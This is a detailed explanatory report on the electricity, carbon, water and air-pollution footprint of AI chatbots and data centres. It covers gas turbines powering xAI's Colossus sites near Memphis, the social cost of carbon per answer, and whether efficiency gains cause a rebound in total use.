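Business customers and developers are another large group. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud division, which serves outside companies as well as business users of Gemini. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so its cloud business may use as much computing as all of OpenAI. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on computers that OpenAI's capacity figures probably leave out. Epoch AI thinks those computers might add 25% to OpenAI's total.

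Google's text volumes give some idea of the split between outside developers and Google's own products. In May 2026 its systems processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to Pichai. Developers and companies using the models through Google's programming interfaces accounted for 19 billion tokens a minute, about a quarter of the total. The rest includes Search, the Gemini app and Google's other products.

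Agents can use more electricity in total than chat with far fewer users, because each task uses so much more. At Zeke Hausfather's estimate of 150 Wh per coding prompt, seven million prompts a day would use as much electricity as 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages at 0.42 Wh each. Google's coding platform Antigravity had 2.4 million weekly users in July 2026, according to Pichai. If each of them sent three such prompts a day, they would reach that total.

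Google's own staff were also processing more than three trillion tokens a day through their AI developer tools in May. At 53 to 69 Wh per million tokens, the range estimated from Hausfather's and Simon Couch's logs, that would use 58 to 76 GWh a year, or about a quarter to a third of the lowest estimate for all ChatGPT users in mid-2025. At OpenAI, agentic work through Codex accounts for 99.8% of weekly output tokens, according to the company's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). That figure seems to cover OpenAI's own staff, not its customers, and doesn't measure the share among ChatGPT users.

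Images probably add less to the total than one might expect. People had made more than 50 billion of them with Google's Nano Banana models by May 2026, according to Pichai. At 1.2 Wh each, the median in Bahi's database, they would have used about 60 GWh. With the range of published estimates per image, the total could be anywhere from about 30 to 650 GWh. Video could use far more, but neither Google nor OpenAI has given a clip count that would allow a similar calculation.

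Recommendation systems, which pick the posts and advertisements in a social media feed, get much less attention than chatbots but may use more electricity. Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Outside estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest that recommendations used about half of Meta's computing in mid-2025, before the company shifted towards its own large models. Half of Meta's share is 5%, and 5% of the 93 TWh estimate for 2025 is 4.7 TWh, three times the highest estimate for ChatGPT's answers at that year's volume. Google and other companies also run such systems.

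Estimates of AI's electricity use may be too high if they assume that every chip sold is running at full power. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, but only the equivalent of 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. Counting every chip sold would overstate electricity use by a quarter to two-thirds. Working chips also rarely draw their full power. If the data centres can draw at most 20 gigawatts and average 70% of that, they use about 120 TWh a year, compared with 175 TWh at full power.

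Error in the per-query estimates accounts for the remainder, and there is no good way to tell how much that is. Google's token count offers a partial check. At the same 53 to 69 Wh per million tokens, processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month would take 2 to 2.6 TWh a year. Those rates suit coding agents, which mostly reread stored text. If all the tokens were fresh input, at Couch's rate of 390 Wh per million, the total would be 15 TWh. Google's share of the chips suggests that it uses a quarter of the world's AI electricity, or about 44 TWh. All the text that its models process, for consumers and companies together, seems to take well under half of that. An error in the estimate for the average ChatGPT query can't be the main explanation for this gap.

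Estimating the total for consumer chat requires some guesswork. If all other chatbots together use as much electricity as ChatGPT, and every Google search gets an AI answer, the total for mid-2026 is between 1 and 7 TWh, or about 0.6 to 4% of 175 TWh. Both assumptions probably overstate actual use.

That share covers only the answers. If OpenAI's even split between development and inference holds for the other companies, including chatbots' part of development would roughly double their share, to between 1 and 8%.

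## What harm does the electricity do, and who pays for it?

Aczel and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's answers use 383 GWh of electricity in a year, which causes emissions of about 160,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is roughly 420 grams per kilowatt-hour, the average for the world's power plants. But few data centres run on the average mix, and producing the same answer can emit 18 times as much carbon on one country's grid as on another's.

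### The same answer on different grids

Aczel and colleagues compare the grids of the 20 largest data-centre hubs with the world average. The table applies their comparison to an answer that uses 0.42 Wh.

| Grid | Compared with the world average | Grams per kWh | Grams per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 62% higher | 680 | 0.29 |
| India | 51% higher | 630 | 0.27 |
| Mainland China | 21% higher | 510 | 0.21 |
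| World average | – | 420 | 0.18 |
| United States | 18% lower | 340 | 0.14 |
| Germany | 24% lower | 320 | 0.13 |
| Switzerland | 91% lower | 37 | 0.02 |

Nearly half of the world's data centres are in the United States, so for an American chatbot the US row is probably a better guess than the world average.

Google's published figure for the median Gemini prompt is 0.03 grams, below every row except Switzerland's. It is low because the prompt uses only 0.24 Wh and because the market-based method credits Google for the clean power it buys. The prompt's electricity causes 0.023 grams of emissions at Google's market-based rate of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, but 0.083 grams at the location-based rate of 345 grams.

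The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that the location-based rate is almost four times as high. The gap in the whole footprint is smaller because Elsworth and colleagues also count 0.010 grams for making the hardware, which power contracts don't change. This brings the location-based total to about 0.09 grams, nearly three times the published figure.

### What one more query adds

A grid's average emissions are the right figure for dividing its total carbon emissions among its users, but they are a poor guide to the effect of new demand. That effect depends on marginal emissions, which come from the plants that run because of the extra demand.

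Suppose a grid gets half its electricity from nuclear reactors and half from gas plants that emit 450 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The average is 225 grams. But the reactors already run at full output, so when a data centre needs another kilowatt-hour, a gas plant burns more fuel and emits 450 grams. On a grid with a lot of wind power, the same kilowatt-hour might cause almost no emissions on a windy night. Over several years, emissions depend mainly on which plants companies build to meet the demand and which old ones they keep open.

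In the United States, many of the new plants burn gas. Ostrovsky estimates that data centres got about 60% of their power from nonrenewable sources in 2020 and about 65% in 2026, compared with 57% for the US grid as a whole. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that gas-fired capacity in development for direct supply to US data centres nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 gigawatts. Nearly half of the proposed equipment is engines and simple turbines, which emit more per kilowatt-hour than the combined-cycle plants that utilities usually build.

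According to WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA's largest coal plant for climate pollution*, the Southern Environmental Law Center calculated that 59 gas turbines near Memphis, with a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, would emit 7 to 8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year if they ran full time. They would generate 12.3 TWh in that year, which works out to roughly 520 to 650 grams per kilowatt-hour (the range allows for either American or metric tons). A 0.42 Wh answer powered by these turbines would cause 0.22 to 0.27 grams of emissions, 1.5 to 1.9 times as much as one powered by the average US mix.

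*State of AI Climate Impact 2026*, a briefing by the climate writer Ketan Joshi, makes the most forceful case against the industry (Joshi, 2026). It reports that fossil fuels' share of the generation waiting for a US grid connection rose from 26% in August 2024 to 51% in August 2026. The figures from Qiang and colleagues and from Ostrovsky point in the same direction, although many projects in such queues never get built. Joshi also says that major US data-centre projects are getting 70% of their power from fossil fuels, but that figure covers only a selection of projects.

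Joshi's comparison with aviation is harder to accept. He says that AI may already emit more over its life cycle than all international aviation, which emits several hundred million tonnes a year. Aczel and colleagues put the emissions from AI's electricity at 40 million tonnes in 2025. Even if AI now uses 175 TWh a year, all from turbines emitting 650 grams per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would emit about 114 million tonnes. For Joshi's claim to hold, making the chips and buildings would have to emit several times as much again.

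### Making the hardware

Hardware manufacturing accounts for about 30% of Google's market-based emissions figure for a prompt and about 11% of the location-based one. Buying more clean power therefore increases hardware's share of the footprint a company reports.

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports a life-cycle study of one model, Mistral Large 2. The company worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition, and two other consultancies reviewed the study. The study covers the manufacture of the hardware and the electricity for chips, processors and cooling, calculated with the location-based method, but not users' devices.

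| Impact | One 400-token answer | Mistral Large 2 up to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 1.14 g CO2 equivalent | 20,400 tonnes |
| Water consumed | 45 mL | 281 million litres |
| Scarce materials used up | 0.16 mg antimony equivalent | 660 kg |

The last row converts every metal and mineral into the amount of antimony, a scarce element, that would deplete the world's reserves to the same degree. One kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kilograms of antimony, so one answer uses up the equivalent of about 0.07 milligrams of gold.

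The figures for a single answer exclude training. Mistral AI describes the figures in the last column both as the footprint of training and as the total after 18 months of use, so it is unclear how much comes from answering queries. About 18 billion answers at 1.14 grams each would add up to 20,400 tonnes. ChatGPT was handling that many queries a week in mid-2025.

Mistral's 1.14 grams is about 12 times the location-based figure for a Gemini prompt. A dirtier grid can't explain the gap, because a prompt that uses 0.24 Wh would cause only 0.16 grams even in Indonesia. Mistral's answer must use far more electricity, or its figure must include far more manufacturing, or both. Outsiders can't tell which, because the company published neither the energy per answer nor the share of emissions due to hardware.

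Mistral AI calls the study "a first approximation" and says it had to estimate the impact of making GPUs, a significant part of the total, because no reliable inventory exists. The study found that impacts rise roughly in proportion to model size. Its result is therefore useful evidence about one model but a poor basis for estimating the footprint of chatbots in general.

The hardware also causes harm after the company has finished with it. UNRIC reports that AI equipment could produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030, and that low-income countries with few safeguards would process much of it.

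### From five drops of water to a bottle

According to Elsworth and colleagues' summary, *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Pengfei Li and colleagues, first appeared in 2023) estimated that GPT-3, running in Microsoft's US data centres, used a 500 mL bottle of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length answers, or 10 to 50 mL each. The best-known claim about AI and water, that a single answer uses a whole bottle, goes back to this paper.

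In later versions of the claim, a single answer uses the whole bottle. Feedbagel's *AI queries consume significant water resources*, a 2026 item on a news aggregator, gives 519 mL for one 100-word email. Even at 9.9 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, the high world average that Aczel and colleagues use, that email would need about 52 Wh of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a prompt with 100,000 tokens of documents uses less than that.

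The original range of 10 to 50 mL per answer also looks high for today's chatbots. At 9.9 litres per kilowatt-hour, it corresponds to 1 to 5 Wh. An early model on a lightly loaded server may well have used that much, but recent estimates for a short question are a few tenths of a watt-hour.

| Source | What the figure covers | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | Cooling at Google's data centres, median Gemini prompt | 0.26 mL |
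| Altman | Not stated, average ChatGPT query | 0.3 mL |
| Aczel and colleagues | Power generation, ChatGPT text prompt | 4.2 mL |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3 answer in Microsoft's US data centres | 10–50 mL |
| Aczel and colleagues | Power generation, one AI image | 29 mL |
| Mistral AI | Life cycle, 400-token answer | 45 mL |

News reports have confused the two figures from Aczel and colleagues. Free Press Journal's *AI could use water equal to 1.3 billion people by 2030* gives 29 mL for a standard text prompt and 3.8 billion litres a year for 2.5 billion prompts a day. But at 29 mL per prompt, the yearly total would be 26 billion litres. The reported 3.8 billion litres works out to 4.2 mL per prompt.

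The 4.2 mL is still 16 times Google's figure, mainly because Google counts the water that evaporates at its data centres (1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing), while Aczel and colleagues count the water that the power plants use.

Aczel and colleagues estimate that the US grid uses 43–66% less water per kilowatt-hour than the world average, which puts US use at roughly 3.4 to 5.6 litres. At that rate, generating the 0.24 Wh for one prompt takes 0.8 to 1.3 mL. Adding Google's 0.26 mL for cooling gives 1.1 to 1.6 mL per prompt, which is four to six times the published figure but still about a third of a teaspoon at most.

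The world average of 9.9 litres is also misleading because the figures are highest in countries with a lot of hydropower, where water evaporates from reservoirs. Brazil's grid uses almost three times the world average and Sweden's about twice. By this count, an answer generated in Sweden causes very little carbon pollution but uses about 9 mL of water, several times as much as in the United States. Whether that does any harm depends on how much water the region has, and many reservoirs would exist anyway for irrigation or flood control.

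For the same reason, a global total in litres is a poor measure of damage. Water shortages are local, so the harm depends on where the water is used. The 3.8 billion litres a year attributed to ChatGPT would cover the minimum domestic needs of about 500,000 people in Sub-Saharan Africa, but saving the water in Virginia would not deliver it to them.

Microsoft's data centres at Middenmeer in the Netherlands used about 84 million litres of water in 2021, or 2% of that global total. Aczel and colleagues report that there was a severe drought that year and that earlier estimates had been 12 to 20 million litres. Local farmers have opposed the site ever since. In Querétaro, Mexico, data centres draw on water supplies during long droughts, according to UNRIC.

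UNRIC also cites Uruguay, where a drought in 2023 depleted Montevideo's reserves and made the tap water unsafe to drink. The water-intensive data centre planned there had not been built, so it can't have caused the shortage, but the shortage shows why residents might object to a large new user of water.

The season matters because cooling towers evaporate the most water on hot days, when rivers are often low. Google's 0.26 mL figure comes from an annual average across its data centres, so it doesn't show these differences. Elsworth and colleagues say that Google's new data centres in water-stressed places will normally use air cooling. That protects the local supply, though it can shift some water use to power plants elsewhere.

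### Gas turbines in Memphis

The clearest evidence of local harm comes from two data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, uses them to run Grok and powers them partly with gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide. These gases help form ozone and fine particles, which can travel a long way.

The evidence on air pollution around the Colossus 1 data centre is mixed. For the *TIME* article *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025), University of Tennessee researchers compared satellite readings from before and after June 2024. Average nitrogen dioxide rose by only 3%, but peak levels rose by 79% immediately around the data centre and by 9% in the nearby neighbourhood of Boxtown.

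A University of Memphis study was more reassuring. It used a computer model and found that fine particles rose by about 1% and nitrogen dioxide stayed below national limits, according to The Mainstream (2025). Two days of monitoring in June 2025 agreed with the model. But The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality* notes that the conclusion depends on the accuracy of xAI's claims about the turbines. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a small average rise can include very high peaks.

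The evidence is much stronger for Colossus 2. Its turbines stand just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. By July 2026 the company had installed 59 of them without federal clean air permits, according to Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026). Mississippi's regulators treated them as mobile equipment, which is exempt from the emission limits in a power plant's permit if it stays for less than 12 months.

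Qiang and colleagues used satellite readings to compare nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometres of the turbines with levels 10 to 20 kilometres away. They then compared this difference with the difference on the same days and hours in the two previous years. From April to July 2026, the difference grew by about half the earlier local average. No other place among 656 US urban locations had such an unusual rise in any year since 2020.

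The turbines almost certainly caused the rise in pollution. Pollution increased further as the company added machines, and it extended downwind. Two nearby power plants would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause the same rise.

About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase. Three-quarters are Black, and 27% live below the poverty line. Two-thirds live in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorised the turbines. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor that was recently active is 25 kilometres away.

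Qiang and colleagues estimate that fine particles formed from the turbines' nitrogen oxides cause 4.4 premature deaths a year, which they value at $49 million. The particles spread so far that only half of the deaths occur within about 150 kilometres, and 82% occur outside Mississippi. A newer study of how deadly fine particles are raises the estimate to 8.5 deaths a year. Neither estimate includes ozone, childhood asthma or the particles that the turbines emit directly.

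The amount of pollution is uncertain too. Qiang and colleagues calculated emissions of 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour from the list of turbines and how much they ran. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) used satellite images to estimate an average of 870 kilograms an hour from March to mid-August. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the higher figure implies about 18 deaths a year.

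Tests of similar turbines and records of gas deliveries support the lower figure. Gauld and colleagues also multiplied their raw satellite estimate by 1.78, because their method underestimates known emissions from power plants. But even their uncorrected figure, 489 kilograms, is more than twice the estimate by Qiang and colleagues. The two estimates cover different periods, which may explain part of the gap, since the company kept adding turbines.

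Scientific American reports that fine-particle pollution around one resident's house exceeded the daily health standard about a third of the time over four months, but the monitors couldn't show how much of it came from the turbines.

Selective catalytic reduction, an existing technology, can prevent most of the damage by using a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into harmless nitrogen and water. In late July only 14 of the turbines had it, according to Gauld and colleagues. Qiang and colleagues calculate that installing it on a new turbine prevents damage worth about one and a half times its cost over 30 years. But it costs more than the damage it would prevent during one temporary stay, or in Mississippi alone, because most of the people it would protect live in other states.

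For now, the residents bear much of the harm. A court may eventually make xAI pay for some of it. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that a judge has let a case brought by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, go ahead.

Chatting with Grok accounts for only part of this pollution, because the site is also used to develop models and, according to Joshi, Anthropic rents capacity there. Memphis is also not typical, since many data centres use the ordinary grid or are far from dense neighbourhoods.

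### Electricity bills

Data centres can push other customers' bills up or down. If a utility has to build new lines and power plants for them and spreads the cost over all its customers, bills rise. If the grid has capacity to spare, data centres help pay for equipment that already exists, and the utility can charge everyone else less.

Ostrovsky cites evidence for both. In a 2025 study, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US states where demand grew tended to have lower average retail prices. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centres use an especially large share of the power, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. This doesn't prove that data centres kept prices down, because companies also choose to build where power is cheap and plentiful.

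More recently, however, wholesale power prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase, or 19 percentage points, to data centres. Wholesale power is only one part of a household's bill, so the effect on the bill would be smaller.

Some observers blame the grid operator's forecasts instead. In that region, expected demand affects prices, so an exaggerated forecast can raise them before anyone has used the electricity. Prices rose much less in Texas, where data centres are also growing quickly but the market relies less on forecasts. But the operator's forecasts were high partly because companies planned so many data centres, so even by this explanation the industry bears some of the blame.

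The evidence for a regional effect on electricity bills in 2026 is stronger than the evidence for a national one before 2025. Higher bills are a real burden for poor households, but part of the extra money goes to the owners of power plants, so adding the whole increase to the damage from pollution would overstate the total harm.

### The carbon damage in dollars

Economists price emissions with the social cost of carbon, an estimate of all the damage that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide will do over the coming centuries. The US Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate, published in 2023, is $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020. At 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, close to the world average, the damage from one short answer is:

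**0.00042 kWh × 0.4 kg per kWh × $0.19 per kg = $0.00003, or about 0.003 cents**

Using 383 GWh of electricity a year causes about 153,000 tonnes of emissions and $29 million in damage. That is about four cents a year for each of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in mid-2025.

The price depends heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much less a dollar of future damage counts than a dollar today. The agency's $190 is based on a rate of 2% a year, and its estimate falls to $120 at 2.5% and rises to $340 at 1.5%. The US government previously used $51, at a rate of 3%. In 2024, the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig argued for more than $1,000 because they found that global warming does far more damage to economic output than earlier studies had assumed.

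| Damage per tonne | One answer | 383 GWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| $51 | 0.0009 cents | $8 million |
| $120 | 0.002 cents | $18 million |
| $190 | 0.003 cents | $29 million |
| $340 | 0.006 cents | $52 million |
| $1,000 | 0.017 cents | $153 million |

The damage estimate depends about as much on the amount of electricity used as on the price assigned to a tonne of carbon dioxide. At $190 a tonne, using 2,670 GWh a year, the highest estimate for mid-2026, causes about $200 million of damage annually. If gas turbines like those in Southaven supplied all of this electricity, the damage would be roughly $260 to $330 million. A coding task that uses 150 Wh causes about 1.1 cents of damage, as much as 360 short answers.

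Each answer does very little damage because it uses so little electricity. The electricity itself is not clean. It does 7.6 cents of damage per kilowatt-hour, while Ostrovsky puts the average US electricity price since 2000 at 15 to 20 cents in today's money. Except where a carbon price applies, neither the user nor the chatbot company pays for any of this damage, which falls on people all over the world, many of them not yet born.

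The $29 million leaves out the other harms. The figures from Qiang and colleagues imply that the Southaven turbines were generating about 590 megawatts on average, or 5.2 TWh over a year. The $49 million of health damage from the turbines is then about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, compared with 10 to 12 cents of climate damage from their carbon emissions. With the higher emissions that Gauld and colleagues estimate, the health damage would be about 4 cents. The climate damage is larger but spread over the whole world, while much of the health damage falls on a few states.

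The total excludes water because no single price per litre would fit both Sweden and Querétaro. It also excludes developing the models, which would roughly double the total if it uses as much electricity as answering. Manufacturing would add about 6% at Google's figure of 0.010 grams per prompt. If every answer had the 1.14-gram footprint that Mistral AI reports, which includes hardware, the damage would be about 0.02 cents per answer, or roughly $200 million for the same number of answers.

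## Do efficiency gains lower the total?

Using less electricity for each answer would reduce all of these harms if the number and length of answers stayed the same, but both have grown. Google reports that the energy used by its median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, yet its data centres used more electricity in 2025 than in any previous year.

### How a prompt's energy fell 33-fold

The fall took place between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to fuller use of the machines. Multiplied together, these give about 32, so other changes can't have contributed much. They list techniques including mixture-of-experts designs, lower-precision numbers and small models, such as Gemini Flash, trained using larger ones, but don't say how much each saved.

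They also don't show how much of the fall came from sending prompts to a different model. Google's median is the average for whichever model answers the middle prompt, so it can jump when that prompt moves to another model. In a hypothetical example, a heavy model uses 8 Wh per prompt and a light one uses 0.5 Wh. In the first year the heavy model answers 55% of prompts and the light one answers the rest, so the median is 8 Wh. In the second year the heavy model's share drops to 45%, so the median is 0.5 Wh. The median has fallen 16-fold, but the mean has fallen by only 16%, from 4.6 to 3.9 Wh, and neither model has become more efficient.

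A change of model probably explains much of Google's factor of 23. In outside tests of open models, energy per token fell 3.6-fold with a mixture-of-experts design, three- to fivefold with larger batches, and 1.4-fold with 8-bit numbers. Together these would cut energy per token about 15- to 25-fold, but only for a company that started with none of them, which is unlikely for Google in 2024. Replacing a large model with a much smaller one could save nearly as much on its own.

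That is still a saving, provided the answers are good enough. But without the mean, nobody outside the company can apply the 33-fold figure to all of Gemini's electricity. Google calls the comparison "a point-in-time analysis" and warns that energy per prompt may change as models and users' behaviour change.

The median prompt's carbon footprint fell even further, by a factor of 44, partly because Google's market-based emission rate dropped from 135 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. The location-based rate dropped only from 366 to 345 grams. Google reports a 47-fold fall in emissions from the prompt's electricity alone, but with the location-based rates the fall would have been about 35-fold.

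### How fast the tokens grew

Google's systems processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, roughly 480 trillion in May 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, according to Pichai. The total rose 49-fold in the first year and 6.7-fold in the second. It includes use by developers and businesses as well as Google's own products, so it doesn't measure chatbot use. But daily requests to the Gemini app grew more than sevenfold in the second year.

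Total electricity use falls only if the energy per token falls faster than the number of tokens grows:

**change in total electricity = growth in tokens ÷ reduction in energy per token**

The table applies this to 6.7-fold growth.

| Reduction in energy per token | Total electricity a year later |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 times as high |
| 2-fold | 3.3 times as high |
| 6.7-fold | Unchanged |
| 8-fold | 17% lower |
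| 20-fold | 67% lower |
| 33-fold | 80% lower |

Newer chips could not offset this growth by themselves. Pichai says Google's latest chips deliver up to twice the performance per watt, which would still leave the total more than three times as high. Offsetting the rest would take a further 3.3-fold reduction from better models and software within the year. Another 33-fold fall in the per-prompt figure would be far more than enough, but Google doesn't seem to have published one for 2026.

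In the year to May 2025, the energy used for the median prompt fell 33-fold, while the number of tokens rose 49-fold. If the energy for every token had also fallen 33-fold, the total electricity for tokens would still have risen by about half. The true change could be quite different, because energy per prompt and energy per token are different measures and the median prompt may not represent the rest.

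Tokens also differ in how much energy they need. Agents mostly reread stored text, which takes less energy per token, so if they make up more of the traffic, the average energy per token falls even without any improvement in efficiency. A sevenfold rise in tokens may therefore mean much less than a sevenfold rise in computation.

### Google's electricity and emissions in 2025

Google's data centres used 42 TWh of electricity in 2025, 38% more than in 2024 and more than twice as much as in 2022, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). The increase alone was 11.8 TWh, according to New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. That is several times the highest estimate of the electricity ChatGPT uses to answer prompts in a year. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions,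 power use soaring* (2026) reports that water consumption rose by 34%.

Yet Brandt (2026) announced in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that Google's operational emissions had fallen by 2%. These emissions come from the fuel the company burns and the electricity it buys. Google counts the electricity by the market-based method, so new clean-power contracts can lower the figure even if the company uses more power from the same grids.

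Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*, an outside review of Google's totals, shows the size of this effect. It puts 2025 emissions from purchased power at 2.8 million tonnes by the market-based method and 15.1 million by the location-based one. Dividing each by Google's total electricity use of 43.6 TWh gives about 65 and 347 grams per kilowatt-hour. The market-based rate fell by about 30% from 94 grams in 2024, enough to cancel a 37% rise in the company's electricity use. The location-based rate hardly changed from 345 grams in 2024, so emissions by that method must have risen about as fast as electricity use.

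The contracts lower reported emissions most in North America, by 93%. They lower them by only 16% in Asia-Pacific, which accounts for two-thirds of the market-based total.

Google buys enough renewable power over a year to match all the electricity it uses. But the share matched hour by hour with carbon-free power on the same grid fell from 66% to 65%, according to S&P Global. Electricity use also rose 38%, so the data centres used about 14.7 TWh from other sources in 2025, up from 10.3 TWh the year before.

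Google's overall emissions rose by 18% because of emissions from making and delivering hardware and building data centres. These supply-chain emissions grew by 25% and make up 80% of the footprint, according to ESG Dive, a news site on corporate sustainability. Brandt partly blames suppliers' grids in Asia, which have little carbon-free power. The 18% rise covers only the emissions that Google counts towards its climate goals. Those emissions include 11.6 million tonnes from the supply chain, whereas Ernst & Young give 15.9 million tonnes under the standard accounting rules.

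These totals show that Google as a whole used more electricity despite efficiency gains. They cover Search, YouTube, the cloud business and everything else Google runs, so they can't be used to tell whether Gemini's own electricity use rose or fell.

### Rebound, or growth that would have happened anyway?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made coal power cheap enough for new purposes. Economists call the extra use caused by greater efficiency the rebound effect. When the extra use exceeds the saving, total consumption rises, which they call Jevons' paradox. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound requires an efficiency gain and elastic demand, meaning that people buy more when the price falls.

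Rising use after an efficiency gain doesn't prove a rebound, because some of the growth would have happened anyway. For example, if a hypothetical chatbot uses 100 units of electricity, and engineers halve the energy per token while the number of tokens triples, it then uses 150 units. Whether the efficiency gain lowered the total depends on how much the number of tokens would have grown without it.

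| Tokens without the efficiency gain | Electricity without the gain | Electricity with the gain | Effect of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 100 | 150 | Adds 50 |
| Double | 200 | 150 | Saves 50 |
| Triple | 300 | 150 | Saves 150 |

In the first case, all the growth is rebound, and Jevons' paradox applies. In the middle case, rebound cancels half of the 100 units that efficiency could have saved. In the last case, there is no rebound.

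*Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, notes that data centres use more and more electricity despite better optimisation and calls this "consistent with a rebound effect". The trend is equally consistent with the last row of the table. The Gemini app more than doubled its monthly users in the year to May 2026, and many of the new users may have come because the answers improved or because Google made the app more prominent.

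Google's own estimate is based on the opposite assumption, that the company would have done the same amount of computing even with much less efficient machines and software. Brandt says that without efficiency gains and clean-power purchases, Google's 2025 footprint would have been five times as large. But that computing would have cost far more, so Google would probably have done less of it.

### What happens when tokens get cheaper

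The best evidence on rebound comes from prices. Economists measure the response with price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price falls in step with the energy per token, then:

**change in total electricity = (efficiency gain)^(elasticity − 1)**

Halving the energy per query doubles efficiency. If the elasticity of use with respect to efficiency is 0.5, total electricity falls by 29%, instead of the 50% it would fall if use didn't change. At an elasticity of 1 the total stays the same, and at 1.5 it rises by 41%.

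Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated this elasticity in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* with data from OpenRouter, where several companies often host the same open model at different prices. They compared how use shifted as those prices changed from day to day, and found an elasticity just above one for a single model from a single host.

That does not meet the threshold for Jevons' paradox, because when one host cuts its price, many of its new customers come from other hosts, which adds nothing to total use. The elasticity for the whole market must be lower, and the researchers conclude that the paradox is unlikely in the short run.

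The estimate is preliminary. The researchers say they can't fully rule out that hosts change their prices in response to demand. Daily price changes are also a poor guide to the long run, when developers have time to build products that were too expensive before.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, also finds that overall demand responds little to price. It reports some sign of Jevons' paradox for very cheap, fast models, which people began to use for many more tasks. That evidence is weaker, because a cheap model can also become popular when people switch to it from other models.

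A price cut can raise the use of one model much more than it raises total use. OpenAI discounted two of its models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. Daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. But most of the market share that OpenAI gained came from other companies' models.

Falling prices can't explain most of the growth on OpenRouter either. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) find in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that the quality-adjusted price of a token falls by about 70% a year. If the price elasticity of demand were one, that would multiply use by 3.3 each year. But use on OpenRouter grew about 35-fold a year, from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Price alone could account for that only if the elasticity were about three.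 New customers, better models and the spread of agents are more likely explanations for most of the growth.

All these studies cover developers and businesses that pay by the token. Someone who uses ChatGPT free or for a monthly fee pays nothing extra for one more question, whatever tokens cost, so a rebound in consumer chat would mostly come from the company's decisions. If answers cost less to produce, the company can raise the free limits, let the model reason for longer or put AI answers into more products. There seem to be no estimates of how much companies do this because of lower costs.

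OpenAI connects efficiency with growth in its business services. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* reports that software improvements helped cut the cost of running the model by 20%, and says that new, lower prices for Luna and Terra "make high-volume work economical at much greater scale".

On this evidence, a partial rebound is likely, and nobody has shown that efficiency gains have increased the total.

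### The case for optimism

Oviedo and colleagues argue that companies could cut the energy per query another 8- to 20-fold with techniques they already use or could adopt within the next generation of hardware or models. They estimated three groups of savings from published research and applied each separately to their median query of 0.31 Wh.

| Where the saving comes from | Examples | Assumed reduction | Median query afterwards |
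|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Small models taught by large ones, lower-precision numbers, shorter reasoning | 1.5- to 10-fold | 0.08 Wh |
| Running the service | Separate machines for reading prompts and writing answers, routing of easy questions to small models | 1.5- to 5-fold | 0.11 Wh |
| Chips and buildings | Newer chips, better cooling | 1.5- to 2.5-fold | 0.16 Wh |

Because some techniques overlap, they then multiplied moderate values from the three groups instead of the highest ones. The cautious combination is 1.5 × 2 × 2.5 = 7.5, which they round up to 8, and the optimistic one is 2 × 2.5 × 4 = 20.

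The individual savings are plausible, but no one has tested them all together, and a company can make each of them only once. Google's 33-fold reduction already includes several of the same techniques, such as training small models on the outputs of large ones, whereas Oviedo and colleagues started from open models on H100 chips. The savings left for Google are therefore probably smaller than 8- to 20-fold.

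The study's best-known estimate is that ten billion queries a day, about as many as the leading search engines handle, would use only 1.2 TWh a year. This assumes ordinary queries and a further 1.5- to 3-fold improvement in efficiency. Without the improvement, the study's figures give 2.7 TWh, and allowing for long queries would raise the total by even more.

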